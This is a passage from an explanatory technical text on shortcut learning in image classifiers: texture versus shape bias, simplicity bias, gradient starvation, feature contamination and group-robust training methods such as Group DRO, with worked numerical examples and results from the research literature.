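A network may follow one cue over another when they conflict, even if it does not need that cue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cat's fur multiplies the odds of "cat" against "elephant" by 20 and its outline multiplies them by 10, that an elephant's skin and outline do the same for "elephant", and that the cues count independently. The network would classify a cat with elephant skin as "elephant" by 20 to 10, and its shape bias would be zero. But it could lose either cue without making a mistake, since it would still classify a cat with no visible fur texture as "cat" by 10 to 1, and a cat with a scrambled outline by 20 to 1.

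Burgert and colleagues therefore measured how much accuracy falls when one cue is missing. They also had three objections to the cue-conflict images themselves:

- Style transfer copies colours and pieces of contour along with the texture, so a "texture" answer may rest on local shape.
- It covers the background as well as the object, which gives the texture cue more space than the shape cue.
- The people in the original experiment answered by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have steered them towards shape.

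Their own experiment used 50 photographs from each of the 16 categories. They cut each photograph into 9 tiles and shuffled them to disrupt global shape, then did the same with 36 tiles to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of written names, with an extra button for pictures they could not make out. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

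| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT (a transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
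| CLIP (trained on images and text) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The results in the 36-tile column are hard to explain if the network uses texture alone. Each tile is about 37 pixels wide and keeps its fur or skin intact, yet the basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depends mainly on local shape, which fits what Baker and colleagues had found with scrambled silhouettes. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy that the same architecture retained. Part of that gain may come from training on similar images, since some modern augmentations resemble the shuffling.

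The comparison between columns is weaker, because the alterations differed in strength. Using nearly the same settings on 800 photographs, the researchers measured that the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 tiles left 18% of the shape. A network that keeps 80% of its accuracy with half the texture might keep much less with none. Shuffling also creates straight edges between tiles that ordinary photographs don't contain, and these edges may cause errors too.

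Another limitation is that, for most categories, the researchers used the photographs that a ResNet-50 had already labelled most confidently. These probably show typical objects clearly, with several cues in agreement, so a network can still classify them correctly when one cue is removed. However, this selection probably does not explain the order of the results. Burgert and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 networks on five standard collections, including ImageNet and a collection of cat and dog breeds. Disrupting shape again harmed performance most, and smoothing the texture had little effect.

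Kim and colleagues object that this method does not fully account for fine-grained texture. Their test presents each cue separately, using ten categories with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as brain coral. On average, ImageNet-trained convolutional networks correctly labelled 46% of the shape pictures and 63% of the texture pictures. The same networks can therefore use both cues, but because the two figures come from different categories, they do not show which cue a network would use to recognise a sheep.

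### Is convolution to blame?

ResNet-50 and the other networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested are convolutional. A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole picture, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. Many also use pooling, which merges nearby responses and discards their exact positions. In *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, Kayyam (2026) argues that this design causes texture bias and that more data or augmentation will not fix it. Kayyam also argues that the results of Burgert and colleagues are hard to interpret because their method removes neither cue completely, a limitation they acknowledge.

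Kayyam's own experiment uses artificial pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. Every square in the 5,000 training pictures has a striped surface and every circle a dotted one, so either shape or texture is enough to tell the two classes apart. The objects vary in size and position, which prevents the networks from using location. Kayyam trained each type of network from scratch ten times, without augmentation, and tested it under four conditions:

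1. Shape and texture agree, as in training.
2. They conflict, so that squares are dotted and circles striped.
3. Texture fills the whole picture and no shape is visible.
4. The shape is visible but has neither texture.

All the networks were almost perfect when texture and shape agreed. When the two conflicted, the networks' answers followed the texture. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so both kinds of test favoured texture in this setting.

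The experiment does not show that convolution causes the preference for texture. Kayyam also tested a transformer and a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolution and no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. Both did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The preference may therefore come from the pictures or the training procedure. Stripes and dots may be easier to learn than the outline of a small object that varies in size and position.

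The best evidence that architecture has an effect comes from Kayyam, who modified a convolutional network so that fewer of its units respond at once. The modified network relied more on shape, even though the data and training objective stayed the same. The improvement did not carry over to textured versions of two standard datasets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. This shows that architecture can influence the preference for shape or texture, but not that it determines it.

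Results with larger networks are also evidence against a bias fixed by architecture. Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 22% to 81%. Burgert and colleagues found that the same architecture relied much more on texture when trained on satellite images than when trained on everyday photographs, and that it relied heavily on colour for most of their medical image collections. Kayyam argues, however, that changing the data alters only a network's behaviour and not its mechanism, so the bias returns when the setting changes. Kayyam may be right, but the evidence comes from only two classes of tiny pictures, which is too little to settle the question.

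### Adding shading to the shapes

Most conflict tests either leave traces of the original surface on the object or reduce it to a flat silhouette. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, avoided this choice by using computer models of solid objects. They took 100 models from ten categories, five of them animals, and rendered each from 12 directions. They then covered only the object with the texture of another category. They made one version with shading and the shadows that parts of the object cast on each other, and another that was a flat silhouette filled with the texture.

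They tested three versions of ResNet-50 and two transformers. On average, the networks labelled 46% of the shaded images by shape and 19% by texture, compared with 35% and 27% for flat silhouettes. One transformer, SWIN, labelled more of the silhouettes by texture than by shape. The standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 69% with shading and 56% without, far above the 22% in the original cue-conflict test. The later test used a plain black background and different categories, so its figures are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that shape bias depends heavily on how researchers make the images.

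Training on Stylized-ImageNet also raised shape bias much less here. A ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and stylized photographs scored only 2 or 3 points higher than the standard one, whereas the earlier rise to 81% came from training on stylized pictures alone. Even with that difference in training, the large gain on images made by style transfer gives little reason to expect an equal gain on other kinds of images.

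People still did far better than the networks, identifying 92% of the shapes with shading and 87% of those without. Only the people were instructed to look for the shape, but that cannot explain the whole difference. None of the networks would have matched people even if all their texture answers had counted as correct shape answers.

Shading also helped people and networks differently. It raised people's accuracy from 85% to 94% on unusual views, such as an elephant from behind, but made no significant difference on front and side views. The networks gained about 12 points on front and side views and 8 on unusual ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional shape, while networks use it as one more surface pattern.

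They then asked whether networks fail to extract shape or extract it but give it too little weight. They retrained only the last layer of ViT, the best of the five, on the shaded images, with the shape as the correct label. Scored by shape, its accuracy on such images rose from 62% to at least 95%. Because the earlier layers did not change, the representation must already have contained the information needed to tell these shapes apart. The test set included the training images, which inflates the result, but accuracy on images held out of training was also above 97%. On flat silhouettes, which were not used in the retraining, it was 82 to 83%. For this transformer at least, much of the error came from how the last layer weighted the cues.

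### Is fur texture a spurious cue?

Neither cue-conflict experiments nor suppression tests can show whether a network ought to use fur. In a cue-conflict experiment, the correct label is a convention, because cats with elephant skin do not exist. Suppressing a cue shows that accuracy depends on it, but accuracy would also fall if the cue were legitimate.

Fur texture is often a good cue. A network trained on ImageNet must learn to distinguish the silky terrier from the soft-coated wheaten terrier, two breeds named partly for their coats. Cutler and colleagues note that people also pay more attention to texture when they make such fine distinctions. They suggest that training on these distinctions may partly explain why networks rely on texture more than people do in tests with broad categories.

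Wool stays on the sheep when the setting changes, so its texture is usually a core cue. The texture becomes misleading when a sheep has been shorn or when the wool is on a sheepskin rug. Colour is a less reliable cue because sheep may be white, brown or black. A classifier that learned to recognise sheep by the curl of the fleece would therefore work on a black sheep, unlike one that relied on whiteness.

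The experiments on shape and texture reveal little about that second classifier. Style transfer copies colour together with texture, so a network that chooses the texture's class could be relying on either. Converting an image to greyscale removes hue but leaves a white sheep light and a black sheep dark, and smoothing the fleece hardly changes its overall brightness. A network could therefore keep most of its accuracy in both tests and still mislabel nearly every black sheep. Testers have to check the minority groups, dark sheep and white bears, to find that error.

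## Why does training settle on the easier cue?

Part of the answer is the arithmetic that made "sheep" the best label for the half-hidden white bear. Suppose that a network reads the shape of every animal in the invented flock correctly 90% of the time, and that fur and shape are again independent within each species. Multiplying the odds of the two cues is the same as adding their natural logarithms, called log-odds:

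- fur: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94
- shape: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = ln 9 = 2.20

Cues for "sheep" add to the score, and cues for "bear" subtract from it. A dark sheep with a sheep's shape scores ln 9 − ln 19 = −0.75, or a 32% chance of "sheep", so even the best predictor for the training data mislabels it. Fur outweighs shape for every animal in the flock, so this predictor gives the same labels as the fur rule, and shape changes only its confidence. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, in which relying on a spurious cue can lower the error on new data from the same source.

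The outcome depends on how accurately the network can identify the animal from its shape. At 99% accuracy, shape would have a weight of ln 99 = 4.60, and the same dark sheep would get an 84% chance of "sheep". If shape were never wrong, its weight could grow without limit and fur would add no information. Yet networks use spurious cues even when the core cue is always right. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, point out that the bird fully determines the label in Waterbirds, so a lack of information in the core cue cannot explain why networks use the background there.

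### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules even when more complex ones would work as well or better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) introduces it with the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour separates nearly all of them but fails on polar bears. Shape would work for polar bears too, but it requires a more complicated rule.

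The researchers built artificial examples from cues that vary along a line, and measured each cue's simplicity by the number of cuts needed to separate the two classes. A simple cue needs one cut, because one class lies entirely to the left and the other to the right. A complex cue needs four or six, because the classes alternate in five or seven bands. To test whether a trained network had used a cue, they shuffled its values among the test examples, which destroys its link to the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced performance to chance, but shuffling all the complex cues at once changed nothing, even when there were 249 of them and any one would have been enough to determine the label.

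Pictures gave the same result. Each one showed either a handwritten 0 with a car or a handwritten 1 with a truck. Four standard networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone.

In the most telling experiment, the simple cue was right only 95% of the time, while every seven-band cue was always right. The networks still relied on the simple cue and scored about 95% on new examples. When trained without the simple cue, the same kinds of network reached 100%. The log-odds calculation cannot explain this, because the best predictor would have ignored the simple cue.

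It is less clear how far this extends to photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) found in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that networks trained on Waterbirds depend on only a few directions in their input. This fits the theory but does not show that those directions encode the background. The digit-and-vehicle result also has exceptions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that do use the vehicles, obtained by treating the highest-ranked directions in a network as its most important features.

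The meaning of "simple" is also open to dispute. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on the training process, raises the possibility that training actually favors patterns that occur often in the data. It would then favor simple patterns only because nature, or the way people collect data, makes them common.

### Gradient starvation

Networks tend to learn the easier cue first, which is called simplicity bias, and gradient starvation is one reason they may never learn the second. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, each photograph changes the weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. If the network already labels a white sheep correctly and confidently by its fur, that photograph does little to strengthen the weights for shape.

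In the invented flock, p starts at 0.5 for each of the 1,000 sheep, so together they push towards shape with a strength of 500. If the network then learns fur, with its best weight of 2.94, p becomes 0.95 for white sheep and 0.05 for dark ones. The total push falls to 950 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.95 = 95, less than a fifth of what it was. If fur matched the species 99% of the time, the push would fall to about 20. With no exceptions, it would approach zero as the network grew more confident.

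Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Gradient Starvation* with a network that learns from a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Once the network follows the arrows, it makes no errors, so the loss no longer favours learning chess. They define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified, very wide network when two features differ in strength and overlap in the training examples.

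In another experiment, an ordinary small network learned to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. After a slight shift opened a narrow gap between them, it learned to separate the points by horizontal position alone. Longer training and several common changes to the method did not restore the curved boundary.

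The experiment with coloured digits is weaker evidence that training settles on the easier cue. Networks had to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of the training pictures but only 10% of the test pictures. A network given standard training scored 23.7% on the test, compared with 73.0% for one trained on grey pictures. But a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape matched the label only 75% of the time. Colour was therefore the more accurate cue in training, and even the best predictor would have followed it.

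LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, show more precisely when starvation is permanent. They analysed a two-layer network trained in the ordinary way, without the simplifications of the earlier proof. The core cue consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether they are equal, so neither number alone predicts the label. The spurious cue is a third number that usually gives the label directly. The network learns the spurious cue first, exponentially fast, and this then suppresses the core cue. If exceptions are extremely rare, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority groups and 0% on the minority groups as the number of inputs grows. Without the spurious cue, the same training data would have been enough to learn the core cue.

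When exceptions were more common, their simulated networks eventually learned the core cue. An idealised calculation for a single unit of the network suggests why. If λ is the share of exceptions, the spurious cue stops growing once its contribution to the score reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.94 for 5% exceptions, as before. From then on, the core cue grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.28 with 5% exceptions, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%, so the core cue takes roughly twenty times as long to catch up with 0.1% exceptions as it does with 5%. The simulated networks also kept using the spurious cue, in some units, while other units used the core cue.

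*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports the same order of learning on Waterbirds. For landbirds on land, the background's contribution to the score settled much faster than the bird's.

### Geometric and statistical skew

Nagarajan and colleagues asked whether a classifier would still use a less reliable spurious cue when the core cue always determines the label and can separate the classes with a linear boundary. They found two reasons why it does, and both apply even to linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results.

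The first reason, geometric skew, concerns the margin, the distance from a classifier's boundary to the nearest training example. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, ordinary training gradually moves its boundary towards the one with the largest margin. Finding that boundary is equivalent to finding the smallest weights that give every sheep a score of at least 1 and every bear a score of at most −1.

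An invented example shows how this favours fur. Let each animal have a shape value, positive for sheep and negative for bears, that is further from zero the clearer the shape is. The least clear of the 950 white sheep has a value of 0.2. The least clear of the 50 dark sheep has a value of 1, because a small sample is less likely to contain a very difficult case. The bears mirror the sheep, and fur is +1 if white and −1 if dark. There are two ways to meet the requirement:

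- With shape alone, the hardest white sheep needs 0.2 × w_shape ≥ 1. The smallest solution is w_shape = 5, and the squared weights add up to 25.
- With both cues, white sheep need 0.2 × w_shape + w_fur ≥ 1 and dark sheep need w_shape − w_fur ≥ 1. The smallest solution is w_shape = 1.67 and w_fur = 0.67, and the squared weights add up to only 3.2.

The maximum-margin classifier therefore uses fur, although shape alone would label every animal correctly. If a new dark sheep has a shape value of 0.2, its score is 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, and the classifier labels it "bear".

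Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Their bounds depend on r, the size of the core-cue weights needed for the minority groups alone divided by the size needed for the whole training set. The weight on the spurious cue is at least 1 − 2√r and at most 1/r − 1. In the example r is 1/5, so the weight lies between 0.11 and 4. As the minority groups shrink, r approaches 0 and the classifier has to use the spurious cue. When r is 1, the weight cannot be positive. They assume in the proof that larger training sets need larger weights. They confirmed this for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but did not prove why it holds. They suspect the reason is that larger sets contain more rare, difficult examples.

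Statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. Suppose every animal has an equally clear shape, so there is no geometric skew. At the first step, all examples count about equally. If fur matches the label with probability p, the weight on fur grows 2p − 1 times as fast as the weight on shape, or 0.9 times as fast when p = 0.95. The ratio of fur's contribution to shape's eventually falls towards zero, but only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. At that rate, the ratio at 1,000 steps would not halve until about a million steps.

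To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers started with a dataset in which the spurious cue agreed with the label in half the examples and disagreed in the other half. They then copied the agreeing examples until there were ten for every disagreeing one. Copying examples does not change the margin, so any effect had to be statistical. Networks trained with the copies were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious cue, on both digits and CIFAR-10.

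### How easily a network can extract a cue

The size of a cue in the picture also matters, though none of these accounts gives it a special role. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity (how often it gives the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They created artificial data with two cues and made one more available by multiplying the numbers that encoded it. They compared each network with the best possible predictor for the same data, so that relying on a cue as much as its predictivity justified would not count as bias.

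When both cues were right 90% of the time, networks favoured the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they favoured the more available cue even when it was right only 85% of the time and the other was right 90%. The bias was stronger in deeper networks and weak in linear ones. Both cues needed only a single cut, so Shah and colleagues' measure would rate them as equally simple. So simplicity in that sense is only part of what makes a cue easy.

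A mathematical analysis of very wide two-layer networks predicts that the cue with the larger product a × μ has more influence, where a is the cue's availability and μ is the distance of each class from the midpoint, in standard deviations. A cue that is 85% accurate has μ = 1.04 and one that is 90% accurate has μ = 1.28, so the less accurate cue would have more influence if it were more than about 1.24 times as available. The analysis involves several approximations, and the difference between the cues appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure of influence. It predicts which cue has more influence but gives little indication of how much more.

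In images, a cue can be more available simply because it covers more area. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on images in which the colours of a circle and a square carried the two cues, and it relied too much on whichever shape was larger. That could help explain why networks use backgrounds, which often cover more of a photograph than the animal does. When the bird was a 99% reliable cue in Waterbirds images, networks reacted far more to the background than the best predictor would. Accuracy on birds whose background pointed to the wrong label improved when the researchers enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

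How easily a cue is learned (its availability) and how well it predicts the label are hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a cue's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label. White fur that occurs on 99% of sheep may therefore be easier to learn, as well as more informative, than white fur that occurs on 80%.

### Larger networks and rare groups

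Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that larger models can be less accurate on minority groups, even though a larger network might be expected to have room for both cues. They increased the size of their models well past the point where the models fit every training example, which is called overparameterisation. All the models used reweighting, a remedy that makes each group count equally in the loss.

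Average error fell as the models grew, but worst-group error rose. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and gender was the spurious cue. Worst-group error on this dataset was 25.6% for the smallest network and more than 60% for the largest ones. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for a small model and at least 42.4% for those large enough to fit all the training data. The large models made no mistakes on the minority groups in training, so they must have fitted those examples in a way that did not carry over to new ones.

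The researchers attribute this to memorisation, in which a model fits a training example through accidental details that no other example shares. Memorising requires larger weights, and training favours small ones, so a large model tends towards the rule that leaves the fewest examples to memorise. In the invented flock of 2,000 animals, the fur rule leaves 100 exceptions and a shape rule that is right 90% of the time leaves 200, so the model tends towards fur. If the shape rule were right 97% of the time, it would leave only 60 exceptions, and the model would tend towards shape instead. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, and under reweighting it cannot ignore them either, so it has to find a rule that works for all the groups.

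The argument therefore requires that the majority groups be much larger than the minority groups and that the spurious cue be less noisy than the core cue. Simulations supported both conditions. Larger models did worse on the worst group when 90% of the examples were in the majority groups and the core cue was very noisy, but they did better than all the smaller models when the groups were equal in size. A proof for a linear model also shows that worst-group error can be at least two thirds with overparameterisation and below a quarter without it, but the proof applies only when fewer than about one example in 2,000 belongs to a minority group.

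The result does not mean that large networks are generally more prone to shortcuts. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size, and Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet networks were less easily misled by backgrounds. Further evidence of memorisation comes from *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), which found that the gap between training and test accuracy was much larger for minority groups than for majority groups. Shah and colleagues' networks show the same pattern, since they fitted 98 to 100% of the training examples even though the cue they used was right only 95% of the time.

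### Feature contamination

All the explanations so far depend on a correlation between the cue and the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, argue that networks also learn background features that are uncorrelated with the label.

The cause is the ReLU, a common type of unit that outputs zero unless the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. Such a unit learns only from pictures it responds to. Suppose half the sheep and half the bears stand on grass, and one unit responds to sheep but not to bears. Each picture of a sheep on grass adds a little of the whole picture, including the grass, to the unit's weights. Pictures of bears on grass would subtract the same amount of grass, but the unit does not respond to them, so the grass remains in its weights. In a linear network, every unit responds to every picture, so the additions and subtractions of grass cancel.

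Relying on grass to recognize sheep does no harm until the background changes. In Zhang and colleagues' mathematical model, the background features take positive values in training and negative values in the test. The negative values reduce a unit's response, even though the sheep has not changed. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained here has almost no error on familiar data but a substantial error on the new data, although the core features determine the label perfectly.

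In their main experiment on real photographs, Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the representations of CLIP, an image-and-text model that copes well with unfamiliar pictures. The copies had the same architecture as CLIP and did about as well on familiar data. But on several variants of ImageNet they gained only about half of CLIP's extra robustness, and they did worse still on camera-trap photographs. Zhang and colleagues reason that any spurious correlations in CLIP's representations should affect the copies and the original alike, so something else must cause the difference.

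That reasoning has a gap, because a copy could learn to produce CLIP's numbers for "sheep" from the grass in its own training photographs, even if CLIP derives them from the animal. The copy would then have a spurious correlation that the original lacks. In a more direct test, the researchers surrounded CIFAR-10 pictures with red pixels unrelated to the label. The network learned features with visibly different colours from those learned on the original pictures, so it had learned some of the red.

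### Where the accounts disagree

The theories can be compared by making white and dark fur equally common in both species. Fur would then carry no information about the label, so every account based on correlation predicts that the network would stop using it to tell sheep from bears. Feature contamination predicts that the units would still encode fur, and that accuracy would fall on coats unlike any in training. The two kinds of account may therefore explain different mistakes. Correlation better explains mistakes on black sheep, while contamination may partly explain mistakes on a white bear on ice, if no training picture contained ice.

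Some failures fit both explanations. Nagarajan and colleagues gave most photographs in a cats-and-dogs task a blue tint and the rest a green one, regardless of label. When all the test pictures were green, accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They attribute this to a hidden correlation between the label and a difference between the colour channels, but feature contamination would also predict a drop, even without such a correlation.

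The accounts also differ on whether more data helps. In the log-odds calculation, adding photographs in the same proportions changes nothing. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that it can help. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the labels, made up of a rule and corrections for the rule's errors. The rule's length is fixed, but the total length of the corrections grows with the number of photographs. If fur matches the label 95% of the time, corrections to the fur rule take about 0.29 bits per photograph. A perfect shape rule that took 5,000 bits more to describe would therefore give the shorter total description after about 17,500 photographs.

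In their experiments with coloured digits, networks switched cues in the order the theory predicts. The theory also predicts a second switch, in which a network given still more data may learn complicated signs of where a picture came from and lose accuracy in new places. Xiao and colleagues found that more photographs of the same classes hardly changed the background gap. This does not fit the first prediction well, unless their training sets were all on the same side of the first switch.

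Finally, the theories differ on whether a network that relies on a shortcut has learned the core cue at all. The networks that Shah and colleagues tested did not use the core cue at all, while some of those simulated by LaBonte and Muthukumar used both cues in separate units. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts involve the whole network, with early layers mostly encoding the spurious cue and late layers mostly losing the core cue. If the representation still contains the core cue, retraining the last layer may be enough to repair the network, as it was for the transformer that Cutler and colleagues retrained on shaded shapes. If the earlier layers have lost the core cue, they need retraining too.

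## What helps when the exceptions are labelled?

If each training photograph is labelled with its spurious cue as well as its class, so that every sheep is also marked "white" or "dark", training can treat the groups differently. The simplest way is reweighting, which multiplies each photograph's loss by a number so that rare groups count for more.

The four groups of the invented flock have equal influence if each has a total weight of 500. Each of the 50 dark sheep and 50 white bears therefore gets a weight of 500/50 = 10, and each of the other 1,900 animals gets 500/950, or about 0.53. White fur now has the same total weight among bears as among sheep, so its log-odds fall from ln 19 to ln 1 = 0, and the best predictor ignores it and uses only shape. If the network identifies shape correctly 90% of the time in every group, worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 90%.

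Average accuracy on the original mix falls from 95% to 90%, because fur did help predict species in this flock. The loss is worth accepting if the proportions are likely to change. If half the animals of each species were dark, the fur rule would score 50%, while shape would still score 90%. Shape does better whenever exceptions make up more than 10% of the animals.

### When weights stop working

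The calculation assumes that the network cannot memorise the exceptions. A large network can memorise them, and once the loss on every photograph is near zero, multiplying it by 10 or 0.53 changes very little. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) explain this with linear classifiers in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Without regularisation (measures that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely), training leads to the maximum-margin boundary, which depends only on the examples nearest to it, whatever their weights.

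Subsampling discards photographs until every group is as small as the smallest. The flock would shrink from 2,000 animals to 200, 50 in each group. This wastes data, but it can change which examples lie nearest to the boundary. In the earlier example of geometric skew, using fur increased the margin because the white sheep included harder cases than the dark ones. A random 50 of the white sheep would probably include none of those harder cases, so the classifier would gain no margin by using fur.

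In experiments with large networks, Sagawa and colleagues found that overparameterisation increased error on the worst group when the training data were reweighted, but reduced it when the data were subsampled. On the CelebA portraits, a large network trained on a balanced subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for a small network trained with reweighting.

Reweighting can also act like subsampling if training stops early. Many programs implement the weights by drawing photographs at random, with each group equally likely. In 2,000 draws from the flock, each dark sheep appears about ten times, but only about 390 of the 950 white ones appear at all. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is one reason reweighting works best when training is short.

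### Group DRO

Equal weights correct for a group's size, but a group can also be difficult for other reasons. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) adjusts the weights during training according to how badly the network is doing on each group. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g when the network's weights are θ, the aim is to find

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

The group with the largest loss may change from one step to the next, and an earlier algorithm that always picked the current worst group was sometimes unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a share q_g. The shares are never negative and add up to 1. Training raises the shares of groups with high losses while it lowers the weighted loss, the sum of q_g × L_g(θ). For any fixed network, the highest possible weighted loss puts the whole share on the worst group, so the problem is the same as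 before. Each step of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a photograph from one of the groups and calculate its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply that group's share by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide all the shares by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Change the network's weights to reduce ℓ, with a step proportional to the group's share.

Suppose all four shares in the flock are 0.25, η is 0.1, and the network gives every white animal a 95% chance of being a sheep. It gives a dark sheep only a 5% chance, so the loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.0. Drawing a dark sheep raises its group's share to 0.25 × e^0.3 = 0.337, or 0.31 after the division. A white sheep has a loss of only 0.05, so drawing one barely changes its group's share. The dark sheep's share keeps growing until the network stops misclassifying them.

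Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, some choice of fixed weights gives the same result as Group DRO, although finding those weights requires solving the Group DRO problem anyway. The loss of a neural network is not convex, and suitable weights may not exist. In their counterexample, which has two training points and one adjustable number, Group DRO finds a setting where the larger loss is 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a setting where one point has a loss of 1.

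### Why Group DRO needed regularisation

Group DRO did not work well at first. With the usual training settings, the network labelled every Waterbirds training photograph correctly, and on CelebA its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as with standard training. When a network fits every training photograph, its average loss and its largest group loss are both near zero, so neither objective separates good solutions from bad ones. The failure appears only on new photographs, because the network memorised the exceptions.

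Sagawa and colleagues therefore made memorisation harder. In some runs they raised the coefficient of the penalty on large weights from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0, and in others they stopped training after a few passes through the data. The table gives their test results on Waterbirds.

| Setting | Standard training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
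| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
| Strong penalty and group adjustment | not applicable | 90.5% | 93.7% |

Regularisation alone made standard training much worse. A network that cannot memorise its training photographs has to get some of them wrong, and minimising the average loss tends to put those errors in the rare groups. Under the strong penalty, standard training reached only 35.7% training accuracy on its worst group, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO.

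Under the strong penalty, accuracy fell 15.4 points from training to test on the smallest group but only 1.0 on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues addressed this difference with the group adjustment in the last row, which adds C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of photographs in the group and C is a constant chosen on the validation set. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the group that is likely to do worse on new photographs. As in the flock, part of the gain came from giving up some average accuracy.

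In another comparison with more settings, Group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group and reweighting reached 88.0%. Idrissi and colleagues later repeated the comparison and added subsampling. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of settings and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Besides the two image datasets, they used MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a spurious cue for the label "contradiction".

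| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% |
| Reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% |
| Subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% |

On the image datasets, the differences between the three methods that use cue labels (subsampling, reweighting and Group DRO) are within the variation between runs. Subsampling matched the other two with only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds photographs, and it trained about seven times as fast as Group DRO. It also hardly needed regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weakly regularised models, subsampling lost 1.5 points on average across four datasets, while reweighting lost 12 and Group DRO 10.3. They conclude that either these tasks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the extra data.

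MultiNLI is the exception, because Group DRO does better than balancing there. Only about 7% of its training pairs contain one of the negation words, so a network has to learn much that is unrelated to them. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing removes a mild correlation but discards too much of the data needed for that learning. Group DRO might also work better for the same reason on a photograph collection with a rare cue, such as a watermark on a few pictures.

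The high score for standard training suggests that careful tuning accounts for much of the progress on Waterbirds. This tuning used cue labels. When Idrissi and colleagues instead chose models by average validation accuracy, every method lost 10 to 24 points on average across the four datasets. They conclude that cue labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

### Has the network learned the animal at all?

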